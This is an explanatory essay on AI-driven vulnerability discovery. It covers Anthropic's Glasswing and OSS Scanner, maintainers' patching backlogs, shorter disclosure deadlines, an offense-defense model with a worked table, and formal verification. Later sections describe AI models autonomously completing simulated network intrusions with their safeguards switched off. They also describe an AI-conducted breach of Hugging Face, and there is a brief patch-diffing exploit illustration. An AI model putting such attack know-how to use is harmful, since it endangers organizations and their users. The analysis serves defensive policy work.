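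The number of duplicates in the ledger rose from two in September to about 1,650 in November. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), an entry marked as a duplicate matches another of Anthropic's own findings. Many of these duplicates had already gone out to maintainers, who got more than one report of the same bug. Garrity mistakenly reads the rise as confirming his warning that other people would find the flaws first while reports sat waiting.

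Maintainers also dispute how serious the findings are. KIberblick quotes an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5% of findings as high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. Anthropic's own reviews in May also found inflated ratings. Of 1,752 findings that the model had rated high or critical, reviewers confirmed 1,587 as real but only 1,094 as high or critical. Inflated ratings make it harder for volunteers with little time to decide what to read first.

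Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, described the April announcement on his blog, daniel.haxx.se (2026), as "an amazingly successful marketing stunt". In May, hours of checking reduced the five "confirmed" vulnerabilities that Mythos had reported in curl to one of low severity. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that by November Stenberg had received 45 more reports and analyzed 34. He found that 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were of low severity, with nine still to assess. Even if all nine prove real, fewer than half of the 34 will have been valid. VulnCheck links these reports to a newer Anthropic service that sends findings unchecked. If so, they do not contradict the 94.2%, but they give an idea of how many invalid reports the checking had kept from maintainers.

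Most of the parties have something to sell. Anthropic charges for its models and its scanning product, and Glasswing's participants were to pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens after their free credits ran out. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and ends its critique by promoting its products. KIberblick runs its own small AI-assisted search for vulnerabilities, which it compares favorably with Anthropic's.

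None of these counts include the fixes that partners made to their own code, which may be the larger part of the project. Anthropic says Glasswing found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, The Hacker News reports. That figure comes from a survey that only some partners answered, and Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher. Outsiders can't check the figure, and it doesn't show how many of the flaws the partners fixed. Schneier complains that Anthropic just says "trust us". Anthropic says it holds back details because publishing them before users have updated would help attackers. That is a fair reason, but partners could still publish how many flaws they have fixed.

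### Why owners fix faster than volunteers

Mozilla fixed 271 flaws for a single version of Firefox, even though Firefox is also open source. Mozilla employs people to work on the browser. They know which inputs an attacker controls, can test a finding immediately, and decide when to release the next version, so nobody has to write a report that convinces a stranger.

A volunteer maintainer who gets a report from outside has to reproduce the problem, perhaps on an unfamiliar setup, and work out whether it matters for the way people use the program. They then have to write a patch that doesn't break anything for users. They do all this after work, while also handling reports from other people using AI models. Since October 26, curl has accepted low- and medium-severity reports only as public issues, because of what the project calls an "avalanche" of reports.

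By late May, companies using Claude Security with a public model had patched over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks, while open-source maintainers had patched 97 of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them. Anthropic attributes the difference largely to companies fixing their own code. Anthropic has also been fixing its own code, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reports. Comparing that number with the open-source figure is rough, because an "issue" may be much smaller than a vulnerability in the Linux kernel, but the gap is too wide for definitions alone to explain.

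### Help for maintainers

Anthropic has paid for some of the missing labor. It hired the outside firms, gave $4 million to open-source security organizations, and worked with one of them, Alpha-Omega, to help maintainers sort reports. In August it added $35 million in credits. According to TNW (2026), these go toward patching live vulnerabilities in widely used projects, automating that work, and developing designs that rule out whole classes of attack. However, credits pay for model use, and maintainers may have a greater need for paid staff.

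Some larger organizations can do the sorting centrally. The Apache Software Foundation's *Security scanning at Foundation scale* describes how the foundation's security and tooling teams scanned 230 code repositories with Mythos 5 over three days in August. The teams are passing the results to the projects that own the code. Most small projects have no such parent organization.

Claude Security suggests fixes that a person must approve, and many Glasswing partners have the model write patches. Including a proposed patch with a report may save little time for a maintainer who reviews it properly, because many such patches pass every automatic check and are still wrong, as the experiment on DARPA's challenges showed.

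In October 2026, Anthropic tried a different approach with OSS Scanner, a free, opt-in service for open-source projects. *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that Anthropic had found over 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities but had reviewed only about 6,000. Projects that sign up don't have to wait for this review. Anthropic's strongest models scan their code periodically and send reports that no person has checked, with steps to reproduce each flaw and, where available, a fix. Maintainers can tell the scanner which inputs an attacker might control and how to rate severity.

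Before the launch, penetration testers assessed 97 high- and critical-severity findings from an early version, across 48 projects. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers*, reports that 85 met Anthropic's criteria for disclosure, 11 were real but duplicates, and one was invalid. She also quotes Anton Arapov of OpenSSL, the widely used encryption library, who found Anthropic's reports, including raw model output, as good as those from people and sometimes better. He particularly values a working exploit because engineers can use it to verify the flaw right away.

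The pilot is hard to reconcile with Stenberg's 19 rejections. One likely reason is that testers and maintainers apply different standards. For example, a crash that only the machine's own administrator can cause is a real bug, but many projects would not call it a vulnerability. Anthropic acknowledges that its reports can misjudge a project's security assumptions, and maintainers are best placed to spot these mistakes.

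KIberblick's *OSS Scanner* (2026) objects that the service solves Anthropic's bottleneck by handing the checking to maintainers, and that whether this helps them depends on how much time they have. Anthropic does not really disagree, since its own *OSS Scanner* page recommends the service to projects that already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws. The service is therefore useful to a well-staffed project like OpenSSL, while overloaded projects still have to wait for a reviewed report.

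### After the patch is out

Attackers can also use a patch to locate the flaw it fixes, reading a few changed lines instead of searching what might be millions of lines of code. In an open-source project, anyone can read the change, sometimes before there is a new version to install. Suppose the patch adds a check on the length of a file name. An attacker can infer that the old version accepted names of any length, then have a model write a file with a very long name, test it on that version and adjust it until it does something useful to the attacker.

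Project Zero used to keep the details of a flaw private for 30 days after a patch, to give users time to install it. Silvanovich considers this pointless now that attackers can work out the details from the patch almost at once. She suggests assuming that attackers have an exploit as soon as a patch is released, which she calls a reasonable though imperfect model. Under this assumption, users are exposed for the whole "patch gap", her term for the time between a fix's release and its installation. Anthropic's dashboard does not measure this gap, and Anthropic warns that "patched upstream" does not guarantee that many people have installed the fix.

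Disclosure deadlines are getting shorter as a result. Under Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026), maintainers will have 30 days to fix high- and critical-severity flaws and 45 days for others, instead of 90. The change applies to flaws reported from January 1, 2027, and Anthropic will negotiate longer periods for critical infrastructure. The Chinese technology site IT之家 summarizes the reasoning in *AI找漏洞太快* (2026): the 90-day period assumed that a flaw could stay secret and that two researchers were unlikely to find the same one, but AI has made rediscovery more likely.

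The reasoning is sound if attackers are finding the same flaws, because secrecy then protects nobody. But a deadline does not give volunteers more time to write patches. If it passes without a patch, publishing the flaw reveals it to every attacker before users can fix it. Serious flaws already past the old 90-day limit get 30 extra days, and from January Anthropic will publish those that remain unfixed.

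In its May update, Anthropic advised organizations to test and install patches faster and to use protections that do not depend on any one patch arriving in time, such as a second login factor, safer default settings and thorough logs. For example, a waterworks that has to wait months for a tested update to its pumps can require a second factor for remote access now.

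## Whether AI favors attackers or defenders

By November 2026, maintainers had patched 12% of the flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. Attackers can still exploit a flaw that defenders know about but have not fixed. When both sides search with similar tools, who gains depends heavily on the share of flaws that defenders fix in time.

Strategists usually express the offense–defense balance as a ratio of spending. If beating $1 million of defense takes $3 million of attack, the ratio is 3:1. One older definition assumes the ratio holds at any scale, so $6 million would beat $2 million. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) argue in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* that the ratio changes as both sides spend more. For software flaws, they expect it to shift in the attacker's favor at first and in the defender's favor later.

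### Why more searching can help attackers first

A wall is a simple example of a defense that can become much more than twice as valuable when its budget doubles. If a country can afford to wall off only half its border, invaders go around the end, but twice the budget closes the border. France's Maginot Line did not cover the Belgian border, partly because of the cost, and Germany invaded through the gap.

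In Garfinkel and Dafoe's software model, the flaws in a program replace the points along the border. Attackers and defenders both find flaws at random. While both sides find few, they rarely find the same ones, so nearly every flaw the attacker finds is a zero-day, and more searching produces more zero-days. Once both sides have found almost every flaw, few remain that only the attacker knows about. The model assumes that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated, that nobody adds new flaws in the meantime, and that discoveries grow in proportion to effort until no flaws are left to find. Garfinkel and Dafoe relaxed these assumptions in an appendix and found that the basic pattern held.

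The model also treats a flaw as harmless once the defender has found it, which Glasswing's backlog makes hard to accept. A small illustration, which is not in their paper, shows how much this matters. Suppose a program has N flaws, each side independently finds a share x of them, and the defender fixes in time a share f of those it finds. The attacker finds N·x flaws. The defender has found and fixed a share f·x of these, which leaves the attacker with:

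N·x·(1 − f·x)

If f is 1, this is Garfinkel and Dafoe's formula for two sides making equal efforts. The table shows how many of every 100 flaws the attacker keeps, rounded.

| Share each side finds (x) | f = 1 | f = 0.8 | f = 0.4 | f = 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9 | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 25 | 30 | 40 | 47 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 25 | 58 | 80 |
| 1 | 0 | 20 | 60 | 88 |

The attacker's flaw count peaks at x = 1/(2f). If f is 1, the peak is where each side finds half the flaws, and beyond that point better tools help the defender. If f is below one half, the peak lies above x = 1, the highest possible value, so better discovery on both sides never helps the defender. Even a defender who fixes 80% in time is worse off when both sides find everything (20 flaws) than when both find a tenth (9). The last column uses Glasswing's 12%, which is only a rough stand-in for f because it counts patches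 released rather than patches installed.

Garfinkel and Dafoe describe the same problem in missile defense. Some interceptors always miss, so more missiles get through as both sides buy more, and the defender may never reach the point where extra spending helps. A defender who patches software slowly is in much the same position.

They also point out that automated tools may overlap more than people do in the flaws they find, which favors the defender. This overlap helps defenders only to the extent that they fix what they find. Suppose each side finds 50 of 100 flaws. If both find the same 50 instead of searching independently, the number the attacker can still use drops from 25 to zero when defenders fix everything they find (f = 1), but only from 47 to 44 when they fix 12% (f = 0.12).

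The illustration leaves out several factors. Programmers keep adding code that contains new flaws, and Garfinkel and Dafoe expect defenders to win in the long run only if they find flaws faster than new ones arrive. Flaws also differ in severity, and one that gives control of a waterworks' pumps is worse than 50 that crash an image viewer. An attacker has limited time and may use only three of 88 flaws, so cutting the number to 44 might protect nobody. The defender may also detect an intruder who has already used a flaw.

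### One flaw, several steps

Pessimists tend to start from an asymmetry described in *Tipping the Scales* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS: defenders must secure a vast attack surface, while attackers need to succeed only once. CNAS thinks AI has so far helped defenders cope by watching more of a network and responding faster, but that newer models may help attackers more. One reason it gives is the rising cost of running the best models. A defender with thousands of machines has more to scan than an attacker who can choose one of them.

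However, one flaw is seldom enough for an attacker to reach the pumps. The intruder may have to enter the office network, gain more privileges and then cross into the control system, and a defender can notice each step. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) models a network with several defenses in a row and finds that the odds of a breach are very sensitive to how fast defenders detect an intruder compared with how fast the intruder gets past each defense.

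Suppose an attacker must get past ten defenses and has a 50% chance of getting past each one unnoticed. About one attempt in 1,000 succeeds. If faster tools raise the odds at each defense to two-thirds, about one attempt in 58 succeeds, and the defender would need 17 defenses to restore the original odds. If cheap models also let the attacker make hundreds of attempts, a break-in becomes close to certain. After attackers used Anthropic's AI in a hacking campaign, Andrew Lohn of CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, similarly argued in *Anthropic’s AI Attack Threatens the Strategy at the Foundation of Cybersecurity* (2025) that layered defenses break down against attackers who adapt and work at large scale.

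Defenders have some control over how fast an attack can move. They can require a person to approve risky actions, limit how fast data leaves the network, or lock an account after failed logins. Attackers often move slowly anyway to avoid setting off alerts, so a faster model may help them less than its speed suggests.

All of this depends on someone monitoring for intrusions. The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026) reports on exercises in which CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, had its own testers attack two critical-infrastructure organizations. The testers gained control across the network at both, and only one security team caught the initial intrusion.

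The best argument that AI favors defenders is that they can search their own code before releasing it. A flaw that a programmer removes before release needs no disclosure or patch, so f is effectively 1 for that flaw. Defenders can also search their own settings. In a two-week trial, engineers at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) used several models to look for mistakes in a test copy of its research platform. AISI found and fixed several mistakes, including one that would have let an attacker impersonate other users.

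Patching software takes more reliable tools than attacking it, because an attacker can discard 99 failed exploits and use the hundredth, while a maintainer who releases one bad patch may break the program for everyone. Many AI-written patches pass every automatic check and are still wrong.

In CSET's *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), Lohn examines dozens of such arguments and asks how each would change as AI improves. He lists 44 expected effects, which point in different directions, and concludes that no single answer applies to the whole field. He also doubts that it is useful to settle which side the balance favors, since the goal either way is to shift it further toward defense. Buterin, who prefers worlds where defense is easy, would presumably agree. It is harder to know which work would shift the balance, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026)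 treats this as an open question.

### Organizations that adopt defenses late

A society-wide average can hide large differences between organizations. A bank and a small waterworks may run the same flawed software library, but the bank may install patches within days while the waterworks takes a year.

*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) is about "trailing-edge" organizations, which adopt defenses late. The largest technology companies are willing to spend heavily on the newest protections, and their customers share some of the benefit. A company that hosts its services with Google, for example, gets part of Google's security without having to build it. But Google cannot patch its customers' own software, such as an old billing program that a contractor wrote for one town. Most customers run enough software of this kind, on equipment set up in their own way, that they have to invest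 in security as well.

Cheaper attacks also change who is worth attacking. Suppose breaking into a small clinic takes $20,000 worth of a skilled hacker's time and brings in $5,000. Nobody bothers, and the clinic can get by with poor security for years. If a model brings the cost down to $500, the clinic becomes a target even though its systems are no weaker. AI could do a lot of damage this way without finding a flaw that a good hacker would have missed.

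An essay in Lawfare predicts that automation will make the least difference when states attack large, well-funded organizations, partly because big networks produce more data for defensive AI to learn from. The essay relied on evidence up to early 2025, and models have since become much better at attacking well-built networks, at least in tests.

### Tests and real attacks

In AISI's April 2026 tests, Claude Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network in only three of ten attempts. AISI reported that it got through an average of 22 of the 32 steps.

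The institute then built harder networks. The hardest, Zero Energy, imitates a company doing sensitive research, and its designers did not deliberately include a way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on December 1 that these two OpenAI models had taken control of the research systems in every completed run, without human help. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that the newer model succeeded in all 12 of its runs. It typically took longer than five hours. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, reports a median of 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

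The conditions favored the models. AISI had switched off their safeguards. The network ran automatic protection software, but no person or AI was watching for intruders or responding to them. One of Windows' stronger protections was off because it did not work well in the simulation, and the machines lacked patches from September onward. A setup error also let the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the outer ones.

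These conditions limit what a well-defended bank can learn from the test, since its staff might have noticed the attack during those 15 hours. They more closely resemble those at the infrastructure operator that detected nothing when CISA's testers broke in. Real organizations are also easier to attack in some respects, because they have old equipment and employees who click on links. Zorz adds that the institute thinks bigger budgets, better supporting software or a human guide could improve the models' results. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre responded by telling organizations to reassess their resilience.

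Removing the safeguards is reasonable because anyone who downloads an open-weight model can do the same. Earlier in 2026, AISI found that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones on cyber tasks by less than the 6 to 10 months it had measured in 2025. It cautioned that open-weight models might not match the more recent jumps in capability as quickly. If they do, attackers could run a model like GPT-6.2 Astra on their own machines during 2027.

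Tests on real products also show large gains. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes a benchmark in which models try to find zero-days in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, up from 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 39% of the hard ones, up from 17%. Neither model solved any in the top difficulty tier. OpenAI has said it cannot rule out that Astra reaches its "Critical" level, at which a model can build working exploits for many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help, or carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a single high-level goal.

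Keeping the best model away from attackers may achieve less than its lead over other models suggests. In *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking*, Constantin (2026) reports that when the consulting firm set the models to break into a live network, only Claude Mythos finished. The others then closed the gap with a cheap harness, which is software that directs a model's work.

Evidence from real attacks is much thinner. The same Booz Allen report describes the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, as a complete real-world attack by a model. The breach shows that such attacks are possible outside a laboratory, but one case is weak evidence of how common they are. VulnCheck's count of two exploited flaws among Anthropic's findings can't be used to estimate how many flaws attackers found with their own models, because attackers have no reason to disclose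 that they used a model and victims often cannot tell. The count also excludes attacks that need no software flaw, such as the fake finance director's call to the clerk.

On balance, the evidence suggests that AI favors attackers for now where patches arrive late and nobody monitors the network. It is much less clear which side AI favors when organizations search their own code for vulnerabilities and respond quickly.

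### Having fewer flaws to find

Defenders can also reduce N, the initial number of flaws. Halving N halves every number in the table above. When each side finds 90% of the flaws and defenders fix 12% of what they find, defenders would have to fix 62% instead to get the same benefit from faster repair.

Defenders can prevent some attacks by writing programs in a memory-safe language. In C, a program can write past the end of a block of memory and damage whatever is stored next to it, which may let an attacker take control of the machine. Languages such as Rust and Java normally prevent this. Runtime Verification, a company specializing in formal proofs, examined CVE-2024-53104, a flaw in which code counted too few items before writing them into memory. In the safe part of Rust, the same mistake makes the program stop instead of overwriting adjacent memory. The company also proved that the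 count is never too low in the core of its Rust version, though part of the full proof was still missing.

A controlled stop is a great improvement for a phone but a smaller one for a pump controller, which has to keep running. Memory-safe languages also let programmers switch off the protection when they need to. AdaCore's *Secure by Design Principles* gives an example from Ada, which AdaCore's tools support, and concludes that programmers still need to test. Many flaws also have nothing to do with memory, such as the one DARPA's organizers planted in the Java code of Commons Compress.

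Formal verification can rule out a type of failure for every permitted input, while fuzzing only tries a sample and can miss flaws like the old one in FFmpeg. Proofs used to take too much work for most software. The proof of seL4, a small operating-system kernel, took 20 person-years.

AI is well suited to writing proofs because mistakes in them do little harm. Kleppmann (2025) explains in *Prediction* that a small checking program rejects any invalid proof, so the model must try again. Nobody has to trust the model or read its work. AI-written patches have no equally strict check.

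In October 2026, Anthropic and Theorem, a formal methods company, used Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries from OSS-Fuzz, Google's program for fuzzing open-source projects (Anthropic, *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, 2026). Claude found bugs that had gone undetected for years, and it had to patch some libraries before it could complete the proofs. The proofs run to 180 million lines, more than any team of people could have written (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026).

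According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 of the harnesses used for fuzzing the 123 libraries. They show that, within a mathematical model of Linux running on a RISC-V chip, the compiled program exits normally for any input under 64 MB, with no crash, memory error or failed internal check. This guarantee is narrower than a claim that the libraries are secure.

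The proofs do not cover applications that call parts of the library no harness reaches or that use several threads at once. Most phones and servers use other kinds of chip, for which the compiled code is different. A program can also do the wrong thing without crashing, as when an unpacking tool saves a file in the wrong folder, so a proof of this kind would not catch a flaw like the one in Commons Compress.

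A test by the programming blog kirancodes shows that the remaining flaws tend to be outside the verified code. The test targeted lean-zip, a compression program with a proof that decompressing compressed data gives back the original. A Claude agent ran more than 105 million fuzzing attempts over a weekend and found no memory flaws in the verified code. It did find one in the runtime of Lean, the language lean-zip is written in, that affected every version of Lean to date. It also found a way to make lean-zip's unverified archive reader stop working.

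Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part is deciding what to prove and how to model the system around it. Their employer, Runtime Verification, sells help with this work, but the lean-zip result supports their claim. In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) is optimistic about formal verification but gets little confidence from hearing that a system is "formally verified", because people mean such different things by the term.

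A proof also applies only to the version of the code it was written for. If a programmer changes a library, a model may be able to redo the proof with little effort. But a waterworks still has to install the new version, and there may be no one left who could write down what its old billing program is supposed to do.
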